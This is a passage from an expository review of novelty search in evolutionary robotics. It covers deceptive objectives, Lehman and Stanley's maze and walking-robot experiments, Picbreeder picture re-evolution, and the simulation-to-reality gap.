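# Novelty search, local optima and the transfer of diverse solutions to reality

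## Local optima, behaviour spaces and the gap between simulation and reality

Novelty search is a method of automated problem-solving that rewards candidate solutions for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of how close they come to the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first described it in 2008. It is a form of evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that borrows variation and selection from biology. Much of the work on it concerns robot controllers, the programs that turn sensor readings into movement. Its supporters claim that a search not aimed at the goal runs into fewer dead ends, and that a varied collection of solutions is more likely to contain one that works outside the simulator that produced it.

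### Dead ends

Most search programs repeatedly vary their current solutions, score the results and keep the better ones. A standard example is the genetic algorithm. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) describes its simplest form, which starts from a population of random strings of ones and zeros. The algorithm scores every string, makes several copies of the high scorers and drops the low ones. It then flips a few bits at random (mutation) and swaps stretches between pairs of strings (crossover) to produce the next generation.

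The score comes from an objective function, which measures how close a solution comes to the goal. Evolutionary researchers call this a fitness function. There is rarely a formula for a robot's score, so someone has to run the controller in a simulator or on a test bench. Anything that scores solutions, whether a program, a simulator, a model or a physical test, is an evaluator.

A hill climber is the same loop with a population of one. It tries every one-bit change to its current string, moves to the best result if that is an improvement, and otherwise stops. Suppose that it works on a three-bit function by David Goldberg, whose values Yang, in *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search*, reproduces:

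| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 28 | 26 | 22 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

From 100 the climber can go to 000, 101 or 110. It takes 000, which scores 28. The neighbours of 000 score 26, 22 and 14, so the climber stops there and never tries 111. The string 000 is a local optimum because no small change improves it, although a better solution exists elsewhere.

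With three bits this hardly matters, because four of the eight possible starting points lead to 111 and a couple of restarts will find it. But Yang's test problem joins ten copies of the function into one 30-bit string and adds up their scores, for a maximum of 300. A random start leads to that maximum only if all ten copies begin at one of those four points, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Yang also ran a genetic algorithm on this problem, with a population of 100 strings and a budget of 20,000 evaluations. It found the maximum in 5 runs out of 100 with a mutation rate of 0.001 per bit, and in 31 out of 100 with a rate of about 0.003.

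### Two senses of "deception"

The genetic algorithm does no better than this, even though it has crossover, which the hill climber lacks. Goldberg's 1987 explanation starts from the usual account of how crossover helps, in which the algorithm first finds small groups of bits that score well on average ("building blocks") and then combines them into larger groups. In Goldberg's function, the small groups with the best averages all lead away from the best solution. Strings that begin with 0 average 19, and strings that begin with 1 average 11. For the second bit the averages are 17 and 13, and for the third 16 and 14. The gap is wider for pairs. Two zeros average 27, 25 or 21 depending on their positions, while two ones always average 15. A program that combines good parts will therefore produce 000. This is deception in the original sense, in which good building blocks combine into something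 other than the best solution.

*Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) extended the idea to functions with several best solutions. Its six-bit example has two best solutions, 000000 and 111111, and twenty "deceptive attractors", the strings with exactly three ones. The number of attractors grows exponentially with string length, but there are still only two best solutions.

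Goldberg's definition is exact, but it is hard to use outside such constructed examples. Checking it directly requires average scores over the whole space of strings, and as Forrest and Mitchell point out for the standard method of analysis, anyone able to compute those would do better to run the algorithm. Deception also does not explain every failure. Forrest and Mitchell studied a family of functions, some of which theorists had expected to be easy for genetic algorithms. On 32-bit strings, the genetic algorithm reached 88% of the maximum on average and hill climbing reached 95%, and neither ever found the optimum. They concluded that several independent factors make a problem hard, and that theorists had concentrated too much on deception.

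Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use "deceptive" more loosely than Goldberg, as they openly acknowledge. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, following the objective function, does not reach the goal in a reasonable amount of time. This definition can be applied to robots, where nobody can tabulate building blocks, but it comes close to making "deceptive" another word for "unsolved". It covers both searches that fail because improvements in the score lead them away from the goal and searches that fail because the score is flat and gives them no direction. So an experiment in which an objective-driven search fails establishes deception in their sense more or less automatically. Showing that the objective function led the search away from the goal, which is what the word suggests and what matters for the argument about novelty, requires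 looking at where the search went.

Lehman and Stanley illustrate local optima with a robot in a maze, scored by its distance from the exit when time runs out. A robot that ends up in a cul-de-sac just short of the exit scores very well, but the route out may begin by heading away from the exit. They make a similar point about two-legged walking. If the score is the distance covered, a robot that throws itself forward and falls can beat one that has clumsily begun to balance.

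The clumsy balancer is a stepping stone, an intermediate solution that can lead to a better one, whatever its own score. In Goldberg's function, the strings 011, 101 and 110 are stepping stones. All three score 0, but every path from 000 to 111 that changes one bit at a time goes through at least one of them, so a program that keeps only high scorers discards the strings it needs to reach 111.

Researchers knew about this long before novelty search and had remedies:

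- Fitness sharing makes similar solutions compete with one another, so that there is some advantage in being far from the crowd.
- Simulated annealing accepts a change for the worse with a certain probability, so the search can climb down from a local optimum (from 000 it would have to accept a fall all the way to 0).
- Hand-made sequences of easier tasks lead the search through the stepping stones in order, provided that the designer knows what they are.

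Lehman and Stanley object that the first two are still guided by the objective function, so more exploration around it may not help if that function is misleading enough. The third relies on the designer to identify the stepping stones, and for an ambitious goal the designer may have no idea what they are. This is an argument from principle, and it applies only where local optima are pervasive. A problem with only a few of them may need just one of these remedies.

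### Parameters and behaviour

Fitness sharing needs a measure of similarity between solutions, and the choice of measure matters a lot. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) contrasts novelty search, which compares what solutions do, with the more common diversity techniques, which try to keep the genotypes (the solutions' encoded parameters) different.

For a robot controlled by a neural network, the parameters are the network's connections and their strengths, which may number in the dozens or the thousands. The behaviour is what the robot does when the network drives it. A program needs numbers to compare behaviours, so the designer picks a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that summarise what the solution did. In the maze, the descriptor is usually the robot's final position, which takes two numbers. The behaviour space is the set of all values the descriptor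 can take, which here is the floor of the maze.

Many different parameter settings map to the same point in this space, partly because the descriptor discards information. A robot that goes straight to a corner gets the same two numbers as one that visits every other corner first. The other reason is that the robot's body and surroundings make different networks produce the same result. Any network that fails to turn the wheels leaves the robot where it started, and any network that drives it steadily into one corner leaves it there, whatever the individual connections are. With the bit strings, there are over a billion strings of 30 bits, but only 31 behaviours if the descriptor is the number of ones in the string.

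*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) gives this collapse as the reason a search for new behaviour can be practical. Without it, such a search might sound like an attempt to try everything. The collapse is also a problem for fitness sharing on genotypes, because a population can count as diverse and still be stuck if it holds a hundred quite different networks that all drive into the same wall.

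The networks in the early experiments come from NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method by Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* explains that NEAT starts from networks without hidden nodes and adds nodes and connections over the generations. Each new structure competes mainly with similar ones, so a larger network has time to improve before it competes with older designs.

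### Why robots train in simulators, and what simulators leave out

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, write that an evolutionary robotics experiment requires millions of evaluations. At ten seconds a trial, one million trials would take a single robot almost four months of continuous operation, assuming it did not break. Simulations run faster than real time and in parallel, and a simulated fall does not damage a robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, add that simulated trials, unlike physical ones, can be repeated exactly.

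The price is that every simulator is an approximation. Aljalbout and colleagues sort the discrepancies into four groups:

| Source | What simulators commonly assume | What the machine does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics | Rigid parts, simplified contact, fixed friction, a battery that never sags | Parts flex and vibrate, feet slip, torque drops as the voltage falls |
| Perception and sensing | Idealised cameras, simple random noise | Lenses distort, depth readings go missing, noise varies with light, motion and temperature |
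| Actuation and control | Motors that deliver the commanded torque at once | Motors lag, gears have play, and the firmware filters commands out of sight |
| System design | Perfect communication, no safety limits, scores based on information that only the simulator has | Messages arrive late or get lost, and safety mechanisms interrupt the motion |

The survey reserves the term "reality gap" for these differences between the two environments and calls the resulting difference in a controller's score the "performance gap", |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected score of controller π in each setting. Evolutionary roboticists tend to use "reality gap" for the difference in performance as well, which is the sense that matters for the claims about novelty search. The survey's distinction is still useful because a simulator can be wrong in ways that don't affect a particular controller,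 whose performance gap is then small even though the environments differ.

The search loop selects for some simulator errors, because a controller that exploits a bug gets a high score, and the program then keeps it and breeds from it. Errors that were random with respect to the score would mainly add noise to the results. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that simulated robots commonly "explode", meaning that the joints separate in a way no real joint could and the body shoots off at high speed. This earns a high score if the score is distance travelled. Most cases are less obvious, such as a gait that depends on one particular value of friction.

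A solution's transferability is how closely its behaviour in simulation matches its behaviour in reality, and solutions to the same task can differ widely in it. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis found that a four-legged robot's simulated and real performance differed by more than 100% for the best gait from an ordinary simulated search. The difference was under 10% for good gaits from a search that also selected for predicted transferability, which it had learned to estimate from trials on the real robot. These figures come from one team's summary of its own work on one robot, but they suggest that the simulator was accurate for some gaits and badly wrong for others.

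One response is to build better simulators, but Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis doubt that any simulator will ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make the gap easy to cross. Still, Aljalbout and colleagues list many successful transfers, including drone controllers that learned in simulation and then beat human champions in races. Several methods in their survey make a single controller more robust, for instance by training it in many randomly varied versions of the simulator (domain randomization). Researchers building on novelty search propose transferring more than one solution.

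### Two separate claims

The first claim is that, on deceptive problems, a search that rewards new behaviour should reach the goal more often or in fewer evaluations than one that follows the objective function. The objective-driven search discards low-scoring stepping stones and settles on a local optimum, while the search for new behaviour does not reject them for scoring low. This claim can be tested entirely in a simulator because it concerns only whether the search reaches the goal and how quickly.

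The second claim is that keeping many different solutions helps with the transfer from simulation to reality. Descendants of novelty search such as MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution it has found for each kind of behaviour, can produce a repertoire, a stored collection of different working behaviours from which a robot or its operator can choose later. The argument is that solutions that work in different ways should not all depend on the same quirk of the simulator, so trials on the real robot can identify one that works. Testing this requires a real robot, or at least an evaluator other than the one that produced the repertoire.

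Either claim could be true without the other. A novelty search might escape every dead end in a simulated maze but produce a controller that takes a shortcut through a badly modelled wall. The first claim would hold, but the controller would be useless in a real maze. In a walking task with no deception, a plain hill climber could find the fastest simulated gait, so novelty would not improve the search. A repertoire of a thousand other gaits could still let the robot walk if the fastest one failed on a real floor.

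The second claim can also fail in a way the first cannot, because all the solutions in a set may depend on the same error in the simulator or test. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one and every gait in the repertoire pushes off hard against it, all the gaits will slip on the real floor, however far apart they are in behaviour space.

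## The case for ignoring the objective

Fitness sharing, simulated annealing and hand-made sequences of tasks all keep an objective function and try to reduce the risk of getting stuck in its local optima. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed searching without one. They argued that the objective function creates these local optima, so a search that doesn't use it can't get stuck in them.

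### The stepping-stone argument

The solutions worth keeping partway through a search are stepping stones to the goal, and these need not be the solutions closest to it. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a finger at each end when the wearer pulls. Pulling is the most direct way to try to escape, but the wearer has to push both fingers further in first. A program that scored each move by how far apart the fingers were would reject that push.

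Lehman and Stanley also expect the problem to get worse as goals become more ambitious. When the goal is only a change or two away, the solutions next to it usually resemble it, so a score for resemblance can identify them. When the goal is hundreds of changes away, the early steps may look nothing like it. The chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* states as a general rule that the more ambitious the objective, the less informative its gradient, which is the direction in which the score improves. In their 2008 and 2011 papers, Lehman and Stanley more cautiously call this a rule of thumb. That seems about right, because some ambitious goals have perfectly good scores. If the goal is a string of all ones and the score is the number of ones, every improvement a hill climber makes brings it closer to the goal, however long the string.

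Novelty search was partly inspired by a view in biology that natural selection does not drive the growth of complexity and sometimes holds it back. Strong selection removes every departure from a locally good design, including those that might have led to better designs. On this view, complexity accumulates because evolution keeps producing new forms, and a program could be written to do the same. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the view is controversial and that there is no evidence that natural evolution explicitly searches for novelty. The case for their algorithm therefore has to rest on how well it performs.

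In practice, it is hard to recognise a stepping stone before knowing what it leads to. Novelty search uses a stand-in: it rewards newness, which a program can measure immediately. A program that keeps whatever is new should keep the stepping stones, along with much else.

### How the algorithm works

Novelty search makes one change to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which is to replace the objective function with a novelty score. The program handles each new solution as follows:

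1. It runs the solution and records its behaviour descriptor. In the maze experiments this is the robot's final position.
2. It computes the novelty score, the mean distance in behaviour space to the k nearest neighbours in the current population and the archive: ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x.
3. If the score is above a threshold, ρ_min, it adds the solution to the archive.
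4. It breeds from the solutions with the highest novelty scores, using the usual mutation and crossover, and lets the lowest scorers drop out.
5. It checks whether the solution meets the goal, and stops if it does.

Suppose k is 3 and a robot moves along a straight track on which earlier robots stopped at positions 1, 2, 2.5 and 3. A newcomer stops at 2.2. Its three nearest neighbours are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 away, so its novelty score is the average of those distances, 1.3 / 3, or about 0.43. Another newcomer stops at 8. Its three nearest neighbours are 5, 5.5 and 6 away, so its score is 5.5 and the program is more likely to breed from this one.

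Suppose the goal is just behind a wall at 2.2, and the only way round is at the far end of the track. An objective function that measures straight-line distance gives the best score to the robot at 2.2, which is stuck. The novelty scores stay the same, and the highest goes to the robot that has gone most of the way to the gap. That robot would also get the highest novelty score if there were no wall and the robot at 2.2 were about to reach the goal.

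A behaviour's novelty score falls as the search goes on, whereas its score under a fixed objective function stays the same. Once three robots have stopped at 7.9, 8 and 8.3, a robot that stops at 8.1 scores only 0.17. A population therefore cannot settle on a peak, because the score there falls as solutions gather. The archive keeps the score from rising again after the population moves on. Without the archive, the search could leave a region and later treat it as new.

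The size of the archive depends on the threshold, which the program adjusted during the 2008 experiments. The threshold started at 3.0. The program lowered it by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without an addition, and raised it by 20% if more than four solutions were added in that time. Every solution also had a 0.1% chance of entering the archive regardless of its score. The value of k was 15, and Lehman and Stanley report that moderate changes to it made little difference.

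The 2008 paper uses the ordinary distance between end points and the 2011 paper uses its square, but their maze results are identical. Squaring gives more weight to distant neighbours. In the example above, it would change the scores from 0.43 and 5.5 to 0.26 and 30.4.

Novelty search uses the goal only to decide when to stop, not to select candidates. Without that stopping test, it would keep searching for new behaviors even after finding a perfect solution.

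### Two mazes

The robot in the maze experiments has six rangefinders that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four radar sensors that together work as a compass pointing to the goal. Its neural network converts these readings into two commands, one for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. The robot has 400 time steps, and it counts as a solution if it finishes within five units of the goal.

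Lehman and Stanley drew two maps. The medium map has dead ends that lead close to the goal, and a robot must weave along part of a more difficult path to outscore a robot in one of them. On the hard map, the search must pass through areas where the score is much lower before it can reach the goal. On each map they compared three ways of choosing which networks reproduce: by novelty, by an objective function (300 minus the final distance to the goal), and at random. They ran each method 40 times, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

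| | Novelty | Objective function | Random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium maze: runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: mean evaluations to a solution | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze: runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze: mean evaluations when solved | 35,109 | – | – |

Following the objective function helped in the medium maze, where it succeeded in every run and random selection succeeded in about half. It took three times as many evaluations as novelty search, though the number varied widely between runs (for novelty search, the standard deviation was 20,447, which is larger than the mean). In the hard maze, following the objective function was no better than choosing parents at random.

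Lehman and Stanley also plotted where every robot finished in a typical run. The end points crowd into the dead ends with the objective function but spread fairly evenly across the whole maze with novelty search. So the objective function was deceptive, in that it led the search astray, at least in the runs they plotted.

The archive mattered less than the argument for it suggests. They ran the hard maze another 40 times with an archive limited to 250 entries, the size of the population, and replaced the oldest entry whenever the archive was full. All 40 runs succeeded, in 38,324 evaluations on average, which is not significantly different from the result with an unlimited archive. They suggest that discarding old entries may do little harm if the population can no longer return to those behaviours.

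Lehman and Stanley designed both mazes to contain traps. The results therefore prove that objective-driven search can fail on a problem that is easy for novelty search, but they don't show how common such problems are. They are also weak evidence for the claim about ambition. In both the medium and the hard maze, the robot has to reach a certain spot on the floor, and the hard maze is harder because its walls are in more misleading places.

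### A walking robot

The second experiment was a harder test because nobody had to add traps to it. A simulated two-legged robot has 15 seconds to get as far as possible from its starting point. Its joints have six axes of movement in total, it has no torso to counterbalance its legs, and its only sensors are two that detect whether each foot is touching the ground. The robot tends to fall over with random controllers and with small variations on them.

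The objective function was the squared distance from the start. For novelty search, the behaviour descriptor was the position of the robot's centre of mass each second, so two robots that reached the same place with different gaits counted as different. Over 50 runs each, controllers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, and those from objective-driven search travelled 2.88. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from objective-driven search covered 6.8. Only three of the 50 objective-driven runs got beyond four metres.

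The gaits also differed in kind. In 80% of the novelty runs, the robot developed a rhythmic, repeating step. More than 40% of the objective-driven runs settled on a movement of fewer than four steps, which fits the earlier example of a robot that throws itself forward and falls. Novelty search was ahead from the beginning, even though a greedy, objective-driven search should have the advantage early on.

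Most researchers who evolve walking controllers build in some help, such as left-right symmetry or a fixed rhythm, or start with an easier task. Lehman and Stanley left all of this out to make the problem as hard and as general as possible. These distances therefore show how objective-driven search does at walking when it has only the score to guide it, not what it can do with such help.

### What the two searches had in common

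A defect in NEAT can't account for the gap, because in both experiments the two searches used the same version of NEAT with the same population size, mutation rates and other settings. The novelty runs show that NEAT isn't bad at mazes, though the usual conclusion from the hard maze would have been that it is.

NEAT also applies fitness sharing in both arms, by grouping similar networks into species and reducing competition between the groups. The objective-driven search therefore got stuck despite having a standard protection against crowding. But NEAT judges similarity by the networks' structure, not their behaviour, so the comparison shows that structural diversity was not enough. It doesn't show whether combining an objective function with behavioural diversity would have done as well as novelty alone.

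In the walking experiment, novelty search received the robot's position at every second, while the objective function used only the overall distance. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding the intermediate positions to the objective function would favour a particular style of walking. That is reasonable, but some of novelty search's advantage could still come from the extra information.

A maze robot that evolves under novelty search can still sense where the goal is through its compass sensors, so "ignoring the objective" means only that the program picks parents without using the goal.

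### Why expect to reach the goal at all?

Lehman and Stanley write that novelty search is immune to deception, which is true by construction because it has no objective function to mislead it. This immunity doesn't guarantee that the search will reach the goal. Random selection also ignores the objective, and it solved the hard maze 4 times out of 40, about as often as the search that followed the objective function. Avoiding deception therefore didn't improve results by itself. Novelty search must have succeeded because of its pressure towards new behaviour, even though that pressure contains no information about the direction of the goal.

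Proponents of novelty search are optimistic mainly because the world limits what a solution can do. However large the networks grow, a robot in a closed maze can only end up somewhere on its floor, so a search that keeps finding new places to end up will eventually reach the goal. Similarly, a walking robot has only so many ways to fall over, and once the archive contains most of them, a controller can earn a high novelty score only by staying upright for a while.

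The argument for ignoring the objective is good where the space of behaviors is small and closed, but it weakens quickly elsewhere. When Lehman and Stanley opened up the hard maze so that robots could wander outside, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs. They also consider pattern classification a poor fit, because a program can label a set of patterns in a vast number of ways and no physical law rules any of them out.

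In 2008, Lehman and Stanley offered checkers (draughts) as a promising case. A program that evolves from scratch against a world-class opponent always loses at first, so the score cannot guide its search. They suggest that it could try to lose in a new way each time, until it ran out of ways to lose and started winning. They did not test this in the paper, and it is hard to see why it would work. The number of different ways to lose at checkers is astronomical, and a search could use all its computing time on them. A very compact behaviour descriptor might make the idea work, but someone would have to devise one that still separated promising defeats from hopeless ones.

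The other reason they give is that novelty search with NEAT should try simple behaviours before complicated ones, whereas an exhaustive search would try them in no useful order. NEAT starts with small networks, which can produce only fairly simple behaviour, and adds to them. The most complicated behaviours are often chaotic, so it makes sense to try them last. Lehman and Stanley appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations or solutions deserve to come first.

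This ordering from simple to complex can't be essential in the maze, however. Jean-Baptiste Mouret reports replicating the maze results in 2009 with an algorithm that began with randomly structured networks and had no mechanism for keeping them diverse. Searching for novelty alone was again the fastest way to a solution. The replication supports the method by showing that the result does not depend on NEAT, but it also means that the limits on behaviour must explain most of the result. The ordering may matter more when the behaviour space is too large to fill.

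Lehman and Stanley also report that novelty search beat objective-driven search in genetic programming, where the solutions are small computer programs instead of neural networks. They tested it on a variant of the maze and on a standard benchmark with a simulated ant. Two further studies, one co-authored by Stanley, found novelty search useful for evolving networks that keep learning while they operate.

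They argue that a search can use many kinds of information besides the distance to a goal, but they warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. They recommend it for problems with a deceptive objective function, an intuitive way to describe behaviour, and natural limits on what solutions can do. They also note that novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has been found. A robot that staggers to the exit gains nothing by learning to go there directly, because it would end up in the same place. They therefore suggest refining the solution afterwards with an objective function, or rewarding novelty and progress towards the objective at the same time.

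The paper's closing advice goes further than this: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." Experiments on two mazes and a walking robot can't support such a broad claim, and most of the support the paper offers for it comes from a website where users breed pictures.

### Re-evolving pictures from Picbreeder

Novelty search also found smaller networks in both experiments. In the medium maze, its solutions averaged 24.6 connections, against 66.7 for the objective-driven search. For the walking robot, the figures were 87.5 and 272.9. In 2008, Lehman and Stanley suggested that compact solutions may lie behind the dead ends, where an objective-driven search tends to miss them. A more mundane explanation for the maze result is that NEAT adds connections during a search, and novelty search finished in a third as many evaluations. This explains the walking robot result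 less well, because that task had no endpoint that would let a search stop early.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether having an objective damages the networks that a search produces. They used Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures as people breed dogs. A visitor saw 15 pictures, picked one or more as parents, and got 15 new ones. Anyone could publish a picture for others to breed from. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 users made almost 10,000 pictures over seven years. The pictures included recognisable skulls, butterflies, cars and dolphins, although nearly all the pictures that such a system could draw are shapeless blobs.

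A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) draws each picture. For every point in the picture, it takes the point's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns the point's brightness. Its nodes use functions that produce regular patterns, such as a sine wave for repetition or a bell curve for symmetry. A variant of NEAT modified the networks from one generation to the next.

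Woolley and Stanley chose six of these pictures and made each one the target of an automated search with the same kind of network and the same NEAT software. The objective function compared each candidate with the target point by point, both in brightness and in the change in brightness between neighbouring points. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations in each run.

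| Target | Runs that matched it | Mean generations in those runs | Generations on Picbreeder | Mean connections in those runs | Connections on Picbreeder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
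| Skull | 0 of 20 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

Each failed search for the skull went through about 4.5 million pictures. The people who originally bred it needed about 1,100, in 74 generations of 15. NEAT can draw the skull, since it produced the original.

The ancestry of the pictures fits the stepping-stone argument well. The skull descends from pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The first seven or so generations leading to the eye look nothing like an eye, and the user who bred them chose them for their own appeal. In the one automated run that found the eye, the intermediate pictures resembled the target, and it took 4,840 generations, compared with the user's 12.

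Woolley and Stanley tested whether the objective function failed because it measured similarity poorly. They gave the search the correct network structure for the simplest picture, leaving only five connection strengths to find, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded, which suggests that the measure was adequate for that picture. They also argue that a more accurate measure would have made the results worse, because the early ancestors of the eye did not look like an eye and would have scored even lower.

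A more serious problem is that the people and the program had different tasks. The program had to produce one particular skull, while visitors to Picbreeder only had to produce something they liked, and thousands of other pictures would have done. Woolley and Stanley concede that breeding the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person, and that visitors who arrive with a definite picture in mind often find the site frustrating. So there is no sign that breeding without a goal could produce this skull on request either. It does reliably turn up interesting pictures, and Woolley and Stanley propose that researchers judge evolutionary algorithms by that. The proposal is reasonable, but the maze experiments tested whether a search could reach a set goal, and someone who needs a robot to get out of a building still needs to know that.

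The network sizes are also puzzling. Woolley and Stanley explain the bloated networks for the simple pictures by piecemeal construction, in which the objective function rewards every small patch that improves the match and each patch adds its own structure. But the sixty final networks they print, ten per target, all have between 15 and 34 connections, while the originals have between 5 and 75. The networks are roughly the same size whatever the target, which makes them far too big for the simplest picture and about half the size of the original, or less, for the skull and the butterfly. Piecemeal construction could explain why some networks are larger than the originals, but it doesn't obviously explain why others are smaller. Something in the settings of the automated runs may have held them all near one size.

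### Inside the networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), including both inventors of novelty search, examined how the skull's network draws it. For comparison, they used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to train a second network to draw the same skull. SGD, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts all the connection strengths to reduce the error. All three attempts with the irregular structure that NEAT had evolved got stuck in local optima. They then converted the structure into regular layers that can carry out exactly the same computation, and SGD reproduced the skull without difficulty.

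Every node in such a network has a value at every point of the picture, so one can draw each node's values as a separate picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and stays, and separate nodes correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the SGD network, the internal pictures are disorderly and show no symmetry until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other.

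Changing a single connection strength shows the difference. In the Picbreeder skull network, one connection opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In a Picbreeder apple network, one connection swings the stem from side to side. Changes to the SGD skull network just distort the image. Kumar and colleagues chose the printed examples to show both methods at their best, and they published the complete set. They found the same pattern with a butterfly, with a more conventional type of node, and when they changed many connections at once in random directions.

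If they are right, this strengthens the stepping-stone argument. Two networks can draw the same picture of a skull, and so get the same score from any objective function that evaluates only the picture, even though a few small changes to one would produce many other plausible skulls while similar changes to the other would produce garbled images.

It is much less clear what caused the difference. One network started small and grew under NEAT while people chose the parents, and the other started at full size and was trained by gradient descent to match a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues say they do not yet understand how much NEAT matters. They suspect that the absence of an objective matters more, because NEAT produced bloated networks when Woolley and Stanley gave it an objective. But a bloated network is not necessarily disorganised, and those automated runs also differed from Picbreeder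 in having ten times the population and dividing it into species.

Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper about a toy problem and do not argue that Picbreeder's way of searching is superior, but they suspect that large language models have the same hidden disorder. One hint they cite is that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they accept that one cannot tell from correct answers alone whether the disorder has gone or the model was merely trained on more examples. They expect opponents to reply that enough data will remove the disorder, or that it never mattered.

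*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) treats their hypothesis theoretically but doesn't test it. It groups representations into classes whose members differ internally but agree on certain outputs. If members only have to agree on what is observed in ordinary use, the classes are large, and both skull networks would presumably belong to the same one. If members must also respond in the same way to interventions, the classes are smaller. Fractured representations arise when networks match in ordinary use but respond differently to interventions. This definition makes the idea more exact, but it can't show whether searching without an objective leads to the better kind of network.

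People, not novelty search, produced the skull. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that users picked out regular patterns early because humans find regularity beautiful. A program that rewards novelty would breed from a lopsided blob as readily as from a symmetrical one if both were equally new. The tidy networks may therefore result more from people's choices of pictures than from the lack of a goal. Testing this would require looking inside picture-drawing networks evolved for novelty alone.

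## The case for rewarding both novelty and performance

Novelty search does not reward a program for refining a solution, so Lehman and Stanley suggested that it could also reward progress towards the goal. Researchers have followed that suggestion in much of the later work. They accept that an objective function can mislead a search, but they think discarding it is too drastic.

Supporters of rewarding both mainly argue that exploring for novelty alone can take too much computing time. Mouret (2020), in *Evolving the Behavior of Machines*, points out that nobody wants every possible behaviour and nobody has unlimited computing time, so exploring in all directions is likely to be infeasible on many interesting problems. He adds that even Picbreeder's users had private objectives, such as finding pictures that looked like familiar things.

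### Two objectives at once

The simplest way to reward both novelty and performance is to give each solution a separate score for each. Adding the scores would mean deciding how much performance a given amount of novelty is worth. Multi-objective algorithms avoid that decision by using Pareto dominance. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one, and the algorithm favors solutions that no other solution dominates.

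In the earlier straight-track example, the goal is just behind the wall at 2.2. The robot at 2.2 is almost at the goal but has a novelty score of only 0.43, while the robot at 8 has a novelty score of 5.5 but is nearly six units from the goal. Neither dominates the other, so the program breeds from both. A robot that stops at 2.6 is farther from the goal than the one at 2.2 and has a lower novelty score, 0.37, so the program drops it first.

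Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed this approach from 2009 onwards under the name "behavioural diversity". Their 2012 method measures how much a solution's behaviour differs from those in the current population, while Mouret's 2011 method compares it with earlier behaviours, as novelty search does. Mouret writes in his review that keeping a population behaviourally diverse improves objective-driven search in most situations, though he is partly reviewing his own work.

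Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments left open whether rewarding both novelty and performance would work. Mouret tested this on a maze in *Novelty-based Multiobjectivization* (2011). Rewarding both took about as many iterations as novelty search alone and was better at fine-tuning the robot's behaviour. In that maze, at least, the search did not get stuck in a local optimum when the objective function was restored. Robots in a dead end may score well on performance, but they can't take over the population while robots elsewhere are more novel.

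### Competing only with neighbours

This method still ranks every solution's performance on a single scale. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, object that different kinds of solution have different limits. A cheetah's body lets it move faster than an ant. If both compete on speed, the search will spend most of its effort on cheetahs and never find the fastest possible ant.

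Their alternative, novelty search with local competition, keeps the novelty score but replaces the performance score with a count of how many of a solution's 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour space perform worse than it does. An ant that outruns all 15 of its neighbours scores 15, while a cheetah that outruns only three of its neighbours scores 3, even though the cheetah is much faster than the ant. The program then looks for solutions that no other solution dominates on novelty and this local score.

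Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated creatures whose bodies and controllers evolve together. Performance was the distance a creature travelled, and the descriptor was its height, mass and number of active joints. They compared four set-ups: performance only, novelty only, novelty with global performance, and novelty with local competition. They ran each set-up 15 times for 500 generations, with a population of 1,000.

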